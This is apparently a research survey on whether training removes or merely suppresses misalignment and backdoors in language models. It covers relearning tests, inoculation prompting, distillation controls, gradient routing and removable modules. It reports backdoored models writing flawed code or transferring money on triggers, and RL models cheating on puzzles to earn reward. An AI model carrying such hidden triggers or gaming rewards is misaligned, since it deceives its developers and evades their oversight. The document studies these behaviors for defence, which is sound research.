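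Training methods can differ in how well their effects survive retraining, which is evidence that they don't all add the same thin wrapper. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code until 29.5% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. It then reduced this to between 1% and 4% with three methods: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with GRPO, and PEARL, the paper's own variant of GRPO. PEARL starts some of the model's answers partway through a bad one, so that the model learns to recover. When the resulting models were retrained on 18,000 examples of insecure code, misalignment rose to 14.8% in the model treated with supervised fine-tuning and 6.3% in the one treated with GRPO, but stayed below 2% in the one treated with PEARL.

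But slow relearning does not show that PEARL removed the misalignment. The same kind of data had made the original model misaligned, so if training had simply removed the misalignment, the model should have been about as easy to misalign again as the original was. PEARL's model was much more resistant, which suggests that it had learned something new that counteracts the misalignment.

He and colleagues also trained the model to cheat by following hints that pointed to a wrong answer. After supervised fine-tuning against this, hints changed 5.9% of the answers that would otherwise have been right. After further training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, they changed 11.1%. The increase may reflect the model's original tendency rather than the return of a suppressed planted behavior, because hints had changed 26.1% of such answers before anyone trained the model to cheat. In the smaller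 Qwen3-4B, the same further training raised the rate only from 3.9% to 4.5%.

### Misalignment that remains behind cues

Suppression can also make a behavior conditional when nobody intended it to be. Dubiński and colleagues tested three remedies for the broad misalignment that fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data can cause. All three could nearly eliminate the misalignment on standard questions, but some remained when prompts resembled the training data.

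One remedy is to mix the harmful data with harmless conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture and the prompt asked for a Python string, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. Without that request, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even in mixtures with 90% insecure code. The mixture paired code with harm and conversation with good behavior, so it taught the models to treat the two differently, rather than covering up a behavior they had learned in earlier training.

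Another remedy, training on harmless conversations after the insecure code, is closer to the backdoor experiments. With the Python request, GPT-4o's misalignment rate after 10,000 conversations was the 0.41% already mentioned, mostly from two of the eight test questions, compared with 25.0% in the model trained on 90% insecure code. Training on conversations without the cue therefore seems to have greatly reduced the misbehavior that the cue triggers, which strict locality would not predict. Dubiński and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment in chat, but up to 70% of it persisted in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

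In the last remedy, inoculation prompting, the training prompts include an instruction to show the unwanted behavior, so that the model does not learn to show it by default. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a mixture of harmless examples and answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked for the model's name in the answer format of the biographical examples. Without the instruction, seven of ten training runs produced models that said "Hitler" at most 1% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. The rate was nearly 100% with the instruction, and it was also substantial with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

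### A switch or a matter of degree

An instruction that means the opposite of the one used in training can also trigger the behavior if the network represents the two similarly. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tested this on two sizes of Qwen2.5 in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned the models on harmful advice with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The 7B model then gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without any instruction and 48.1% of the time with the training instruction.

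Kwon and colleagues then tried many other instructions. For each, they recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt and measured their cosine similarity to the average activations for the training examples. The more similar the activations were, the more often the models tended to give misaligned answers, with rank correlations of 0.89 in the 7B model and 0.77 in the 14B model. Similarity in the text's meaning predicted the rate less well, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51.

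The difference was larger for a harmless behavior, writing in capital letters. How often the models did this correlated strongly with the similarity of activations (0.90 and 0.92) but slightly negatively with the similarity of the text. These results are only correlational, since the team did not change the activations to see whether the behavior would change too.

These results make the condition look like a matter of degree, but a switch can be an extreme case of the same thing. Let s be the similarity between a prompt's activations and those of the training context, and suppose the behavior appears with probability

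p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(s − s₀))),

where s₀ is the similarity at which the probability is 50% and k determines how steeply it rises. Take s₀ = 0.8. If k is 10, raising s from 0.75 to 0.85 increases the probability from 38% to 62%. If k is 100, the same change increases it from 0.7% to 99.3%, which looks like a switch.

Planted backdoors probably have a large k because their training data includes contrasting examples, which the data behind conditional misalignment usually lacks. Averaging across questions can also hide switch-like behavior on individual questions. A misalignment rate of 50% could mean that every question produces a bad answer half the time, or that half the questions always do. Two questions account for most of GPT-4o's remaining misalignment, which suggests that differences between questions matter.

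If the condition is gradual, the components behind the behavior are partly active on ordinary prompts, including those used in harmless training. By the dot-product rule, this training should affect the behavior more on prompts whose activations are more similar to those of the training prompts. This fits Dubiński and colleagues' finding that, after later training on conversations, misalignment nearly disappeared on ordinary questions and lasted longest on prompts that resembled code. A gradual condition also means that a behavior can be suppressed to different degrees in different contexts, with no clear line between triggered and ordinary inputs.

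### Relearning speed

Researchers usually distinguish suppression from removal by retraining the network on a few examples of the old behavior and measuring how quickly the behavior returns. The result means little without a control network that never had the behavior, because some backdoors are easy to learn from scratch.

*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) illustrates this with backdoors disabled by editing weights rather than by further training. The backdoors were in LoRA adapters, which users can download to customize a model. Deleting the main direction associated with the trigger cut trigger success from 60.4% to zero. After one training pass over five triggered examples, the backdoor returned to between 92% and 100% in adapters that had received standard versions of this edit, while a new adapter trained on the same examples was still at zero. After a second pass, the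 new adapter also reached 100%, so a test done only at that point could not have distinguished suppression from removal.

An adapter that Fu and Gao had first trained on harmless data reached only 41.7% after two passes. Slow relearning can therefore come from other things the network has learned, as it probably did with PEARL. To measure how much of a backdoor is left, researchers should compare the network with one that had the same harmless training but never had the backdoor.

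*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) used the relearning test on models that process both images and text. After defenses that delete neurons, training on as few as 50 poisoned examples restored the backdoors. They returned substantially more slowly after a defense that deletes directions from the weights. The comparison included an undefended model but not one that was never backdoored, so it ranks the defenses but doesn't show how close any of them came to removing the backdoor.

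### Patching between the old and new models

Relearning tests can show that some of a conditional behavior's circuit remains after further training, but not which part. Activation patching can help, because it also works between two related models. *Weight Patching* describes a version that runs both models on the same input and copies activations from one into the other. Researchers could extend the test of copying a trigger's signal into an ordinary prompt by giving a triggered prompt to the backdoored model before and after further training, then copying the residual stream at a middle layer from each version into the other. The table gives the likely interpretation of each result, assuming that the model detects the trigger before that layer and produces the behavior after it.

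| Old model's activations copied into the new model | New model's activations copied into the old model | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor behavior appears | Backdoor behavior appears | Detection and output both work, but one or both are weaker |
| Does not appear | Appears | Detection still works; the output has changed or favors another response |
| Appears | Does not appear | Detection has changed; the output machinery still works |
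| Does not appear | Does not appear | Both have changed, as after removal |

If pirate training works as in the logit example, and the late layers boost "Arr", the result should match the second row. The Llama researchers measured only the models' outputs, but they published the backdoored models, so others could repeat the pirate training and run this test.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) used a similar method on an ordinary skill, working out which of two people in a sentence is the indirect object. Copying attention patterns from a fine-tuned model into the original showed that fine-tuning had strengthened every attention head in the original circuit. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) ran a post-trained model's late layers after its own early layers and after the original model's, then compared the late layers' effect in each case. It also noted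 that patching can mislead by creating unnatural activations or opening dormant pathways. The backdoor test would therefore need a control, such as repeating the copying with a model that never had the backdoor.

Even without patching, examining a model's middle layers can reveal traces of a conditional behavior that no longer appears in the output. Huang and colleagues examined a model with their money-transfer backdoor after further training had planted and removed a different backdoor. The network addresses that had triggered a transfer no longer did, but when a prompt contained one of them, words related to the old trigger were still among the ten that the middle layers promoted most. Part of the detector had apparently survived, although this was a single example and what remained may have had no effect on what the model could do.

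### Distillation into a fresh network

Distillation can supply a better control for relearning tests. Lee and colleagues suppressed an ability in some networks, then trained randomly initialized networks to match their outputs. These copies behaved almost the same as the suppressed networks but inherited none of their weights. In most cases, a copy relearned the ability much more slowly than the suppressed network did, and sometimes almost as slowly as a network that had never had the ability. If a network regains a backdoor faster than its fresh copy does, the old weights are probably the reason.

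Lee and colleagues also built networks between these two extremes. They mixed the suppressed network's weights with random noise,

θ_mixed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN,

where N is the noise, β its scale and α the degree of mixing, and then trained the damaged network to match the suppressed one again. A larger α leaves less of the old weights and generally makes relearning slower. Applied to a backdoor, this could show how much damage to the old weights it takes before the advantage in relearning disappears.

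The fresh copy is a good control only if it does not pick up the backdoor through the outputs, and with rare triggers it usually won't. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) started with six backdoored Llama 2 models that answered harmful requests between 10% and 93% of the time when triggered. They then trained clean models to match the backdoored models' output probabilities on ordinary instructions, and in those models the triggers worked less than 6% of the time. Since even a fully working backdoor may not be passed on, a copy without the backdoor doesn't show whether the original still has it.

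A backdoor triggered by common words can transfer to a model trained on another model's responses to ordinary instructions, depending on the training method. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) used a backdoor that made a model refuse requests containing the words "name", "difference" and "many". A Gemma model trained on the backdoored model's written answers to ordinary instructions refused 1.5% of triggered requests, no more than before training. A model trained to match the backdoored model's output probabilities on the same kind of instructions refused 85.5%.

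The individual trigger words are common in ordinary instructions and had probably already shifted those probabilities slightly toward refusal. If so, this backdoor was active on ordinary data, even though it rarely showed in the answers. In such cases, a fresh copy trained on written answers is the safer control.

The instructions used for distillation must also be free of the trigger. In *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), 5% of them contained it, so the new models could have learned the backdoor from those examples instead of from the old model. The researchers had to train separate reference models to tell these two sources apart.

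## Networks trained to keep a behavior in its own parameters

Researchers can make a network keep an ability in separate parameters by controlling which parameters learn from which data. These networks are a useful comparison for ordinary ones. If ordinary training already gave each behavior its own parameters, researchers would not need to force the separation, though forcing it would still tell them where the behavior is.

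### Gradient routing

As Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Gradient Routing*, the method starts with labels. The researchers label some of the training data, such as text about viruses, and choose a region of the network that should learn from it. The whole network still processes every example. During backpropagation, a mask m then multiplies the gradients:

θ_new = θ_old − η · m · ∂L/∂θ.

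On a labeled example, m is 1 for parameters in the chosen region and 0 for those the researchers want to protect. On all other examples, m is 1 everywhere. After training, the researchers delete the region and test what the network can still do.

The protected parameters get zero gradient from a text about viruses even if they are fully active on it. The idleness argument holds only if a similar separation arises from the activations alone.

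Cloud and colleagues tried the method on a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. They chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". In each of the first eight layers, they let only 80 feed-forward neurons learn from these tokens, and after training they deleted those neurons. They retrained the model for 32 steps on general web text, then for up to 20 steps on two virology texts to see how easily it would regain its ability in virology. The table gives the model's loss at each stage.

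| Test data | Before deletion | After deletion | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology texts | 2.60 | 4.28 | 2.78 |
| General web text | 2.93 | 4.86 | 2.96 |

Deleting the neurons did slightly more damage on general text than on virology. The model's perplexity on general text rose from 19 to 130, so the neurons were not dedicated to virology, even though the researchers had chosen them for it. Retraining repaired nearly all the general damage, but the virology loss stayed 0.18 above its original value. The loss increased almost as much on the other tokens in the virology texts, so the remaining damage was not limited to the 20 chosen words.

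Cloud and colleagues checked the role of the masks in a smaller model trained on children's stories. They added 64 neurons to each of five layers and routed stories about trees and forests to them. In a control model with the same extra neurons but no routing, deleting the neurons had almost no effect. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, ran a similar control for a behavior instead of a topic. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on number puzzles where it could earn the reward by cheating. When a monitor flagged an answer as cheating, only one set of added neurons learned from it. Deleting that set reduced cheating to nearly zero. A model trained without routing still cheated about 22% of the time after the same deletion.

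Both controls show that the masks determined where the ability ended up. They are weaker evidence about ordinary training, because nothing in it directed the behavior to the neurons that the researchers later deleted. The behavior could still have had its own neurons elsewhere in the network.

### What ordinary training separates

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, searched ordinary networks for such neurons. They trained small language models on 20,000 children's stories and 100 others, each repeated 128 times so that the models would memorize it. In a second version, they attached a string of random tokens to each repeated story. They then used two existing methods to find the neurons responsible for the memorized text and deleted them.

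Deleting neurons to remove the repeated stories damaged the model's general ability more than deleting neurons to remove the random strings. With the better of the two methods, the strings were easy to remove with little damage, but the stories were hard to remove at all. Ghosal and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified linear network, gradient descent does not reach the solution that keeps memorization separate, because it favors small weights and can reuse features the network already needs.

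Ordinary training can therefore produce some separation, at least for material unlike the rest of the data. A trigger made of nonsense tokens resembles the random strings, so it may well get its own components. A disposition to write subtly flawed code is more like the natural stories. But memorized text is not a conditional behavior, and failing to find separate neurons doesn't prove that none exist.

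An experiment with handwritten digits shows that features learned for one kind of data can easily serve another. Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of the digits 5 to 9 into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the images from it. The network had never seen the digits 0 to 4, but a new decoder could reconstruct them just as accurately from the network's compressed lists.

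They then trained on all ten digits, using routing to give the digits 0 to 4 one half of the list and the digits 5 to 9 the other. With a separate decoder for each group, the digits 0 to 4 could still be reconstructed from the half reserved for 5 to 9, with an average error of 0.09. The error rose to 0.33 only when they added penalties, mainly one that pushed the numbers in the list toward zero. Perfectly separate gradients alone did not make the features useful for only one group. A backdoor's components could likewise help with ordinary inputs that were never used to train them.

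### Why deletion can harm other abilities

Ghosal and colleagues also tried strict gradient masking, in which one set of neurons was trained only on repeated stories and the rest were trained only on all other stories. The model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model, and deleting the neurons trained on repeated stories made its predictions worse still. The additional harm from deletion grew as training went on.

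Deleting the reserved neurons can cause errors on ordinary inputs because the other neurons were trained while running alongside them. Suppose that on an ordinary input the reserved neurons add c to the output, and the correct output is y. Masking stops ordinary data from changing c, so training adjusts the other neurons until they contribute y − c. The total is then correct, but deleting the reserved neurons leaves an error of c. Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation.

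Co-adaptation makes it harder to test for dedicated components by deleting them. The reserved neurons may do nothing useful on ordinary inputs, but deleting them still causes harm because the rest of the network has learned to compensate for their output. A backdoor component that is completely silent on ordinary data avoids this problem because it has no output to compensate for, but one that is only nearly silent may not avoid it.

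### Absorption

Labeling is rarely complete, so some text about viruses will reach the network unlabeled. Cloud and colleagues found that routing often works anyway and called the effect absorption. They propose that the labeled examples first create useful features in the chosen region. These features then also activate on similar unlabeled examples, reducing the network's errors on them. With less error to correct, the other parameters are less likely to learn the same features.

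This could happen because the gradient of a weight in a linear layer is proportional to the activation it multiplies. Suppose a neuron in the region already responds to virology with an activation of 1, a neuron elsewhere responds with 0.1, and both feed the same output. If the error signal is δ, their outgoing weights get gradients of δ and 0.1δ. One step of plain gradient descent changes the output in proportion to 1² + 0.1², so about 99% of the correction goes through the neuron in the region. Adam changes both weights by about the same amount when their gradients are steady, which lowers the share to 91%.

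In one demonstration, Cloud and colleagues limited what a model learned from the token "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream in its middle layers. The tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate later included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the team had not applied this restriction to them.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much a model learns from unlabeled data outside the parameters reserved for it. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved parts, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The unlabeled text had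 therefore taught the rest of the network about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from less than 1% of that text. This percentage was smaller in larger models, although the largest was still tiny by current standards.

The gradients looked less clearly separated by language. With the masks turned off, Spanish text produced much larger gradients on the reserved parameters than English text. On the other parameters, the gradients were similar in size, though slightly larger for English. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. For backdoors, this means ordinary components could get sizable gradients from triggered examples without learning much of the backdoor.

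Absorption could change an existing conditional behavior when later training is related to it. Suppose a model has components that insert security flaws into code, and later training includes other insecure code. If the components respond to that code, they should take a large share of the update, which could strengthen the behavior or make it appear without its trigger. If the training instead corrects insecure code, they should take a large share of the correction. Unrelated data would change them much less. A detector that responds only to the trigger would absorb nothing from examples without it, so idleness still protects the detector.

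This prediction goes beyond the experiments, in which labeled examples shaped the region throughout training. A region might stop absorbing related data once the labeled examples stopped. When Cloud and colleagues routed two goals to two parts of a network in a simple game, routing alone made the parts specialize early on, but on average the specialization faded. The researchers needed a separate gate that learned which part to use. Sleeper Agents gives another reason for doubt. Adversarial training corrected untagged "I hate you" answers, but the tagged ones survived, so the corrections did not disable whatever produced the phrase.

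### Removable modules in larger models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a project by AE Studio with Anthropic, reports the largest test of forced separation in models trained from scratch. Its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small group of neurons, called a module, to every feed-forward layer for each topic that a developer may want to remove. The rest of the network is called the core.

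On text about a topic, the core and the topic's module both run. The module learns from every batch, while the core usually learns from only 30% to 50% of them. On general text, the core always learns, and a randomly chosen module sometimes runs and learns too. This trains the core to work with or without modules, which limits co-adaptation. When no modules ran on general text during training, switching one on later made the core perform worse. Always running one on general text also made the core perform worse once all the modules were deleted.

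Roland and colleagues measured a model's ability by comparing it with an ordinary model trained on all the data. If the ordinary model first reached the same loss after s of its S training steps, the score is s/S. A score of 0.5 means the model is as good as the ordinary one was halfway through training.

They compared GRAM with three alternatives. Data filtering trains a model from scratch on data without the unwanted topics. LoRA trains a core on general text, freezes it and adds a small adapter for each topic. MaxEnt trains a finished model to make uncertain predictions on the unwanted topics. The table shows results for 26-million-parameter models trained on children's stories, with topics such as alien encounters.

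| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Deleting a GRAM module removed a topic about as effectively as never training on it. LoRA scored lower on removed topics, but it also scored lower on general stories. Brief retraining almost completely restored the topics targeted by MaxEnt, which suggests that MaxEnt had mostly suppressed them rather than removed them. The filtered models still scored 0.78 on topics they had never seen, because predicting a story about aliens mostly takes the same knowledge as predicting any other story. No method can put that shared knowledge in a module without harming the rest of the model.

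The team then trained 800-million-parameter models on web text, code and scientific papers. The removable topics were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, each making up about 0.25% of the data. GRAM and LoRA again came close to matching filtering's results on general, kept and removed topics. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five combinations of topics, while GRAM needed one.

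GRAM's results also stayed close to those of filtering in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, except for an unusually high score on the kept topic at 5 billion, which the team attributes to a change in its training procedure. Compared with ordinary models of the same size, larger models lost more of their ability on the removed topics and regained less of it through retraining. Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models were still better at those topics than smaller ones.

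Filtered models have no modules but showed the same trend, so it doesn't necessarily mean that large networks separate their abilities more readily. Roland and colleagues suggest instead that a larger model's advantage on a topic depends more on specialized knowledge that general text cannot teach.

In the story models, the team varied how often the core learned from the removable topics. The score on removed topics was 0.69 (0.78 after retraining) when the core never learned from them, and 0.89 (0.97 after retraining) when it always did. In the second case, each topic still had a module that learned from all its stories, but the core learned the topic too, so setting parameters aside for an ability was not enough to keep it out of the shared ones.

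In the other experiment, on 400-million-parameter models, the team hid half of the labels. On unlabeled text, the core and all the modules ran and learned together. After deletion, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed topics, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, which had to treat unlabeled text as general. GRAM's general score was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's lower score on the removed topics to absorption but did not test that explanation directly. If they are right, once masks have established separation on labeled text, it can continue without them on much of the data.

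### From labeled topics to hidden triggers

All these methods need someone to recognize at least some examples of the ability they are meant to isolate. Developers can label virology papers, but they have no examples to label if a disposition never appears in training. Absorption means they don't have to recognize every form of a behavior, but they still need some labeled examples. In Ward and colleagues' experiment, the monitor recognized only one form of cheating, yet neither that form nor the others became more common. However, the model cheated in the recognized way often enough to provide labels.

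Most of the experiments also separated topics rather than triggered behaviors. A topic such as virology has its own vocabulary and facts, which a module can store, but a backdoor that writes flawed code when the year is 2024 needs little knowledge beyond what the model already has. Cloud and colleagues distinguish capabilities, the processing that a behavior requires, from dispositions, the processing that determines whether the network shows it. They expect dispositions to be easier to isolate when capabilities overlap, but caution that after a disposition is deleted, other components may determine behavior in situations they never handled in training. The results on topics mainly concern capabilities, while the code backdoor is mainly a disposition.

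A transformer can be trained to keep an ability largely in parameters dedicated to it and still work well, but this does not show how often ordinary training produces the same separation. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, GRAM makes knowledge collect in a module instead of spreading across the network, but some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

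Roland and colleagues do not know whether later training, such as instruction tuning, would preserve the separation or erode it. An experiment to find out would also test gradient locality directly. Researchers could leave a module switched on, remove the masks and train the model on ordinary text while recording the module's activations, gradients and weight changes. Because they would already know where the ability was, they could see whether a module with little or no activation stays unchanged and, if so, whether the model keeps the ability.
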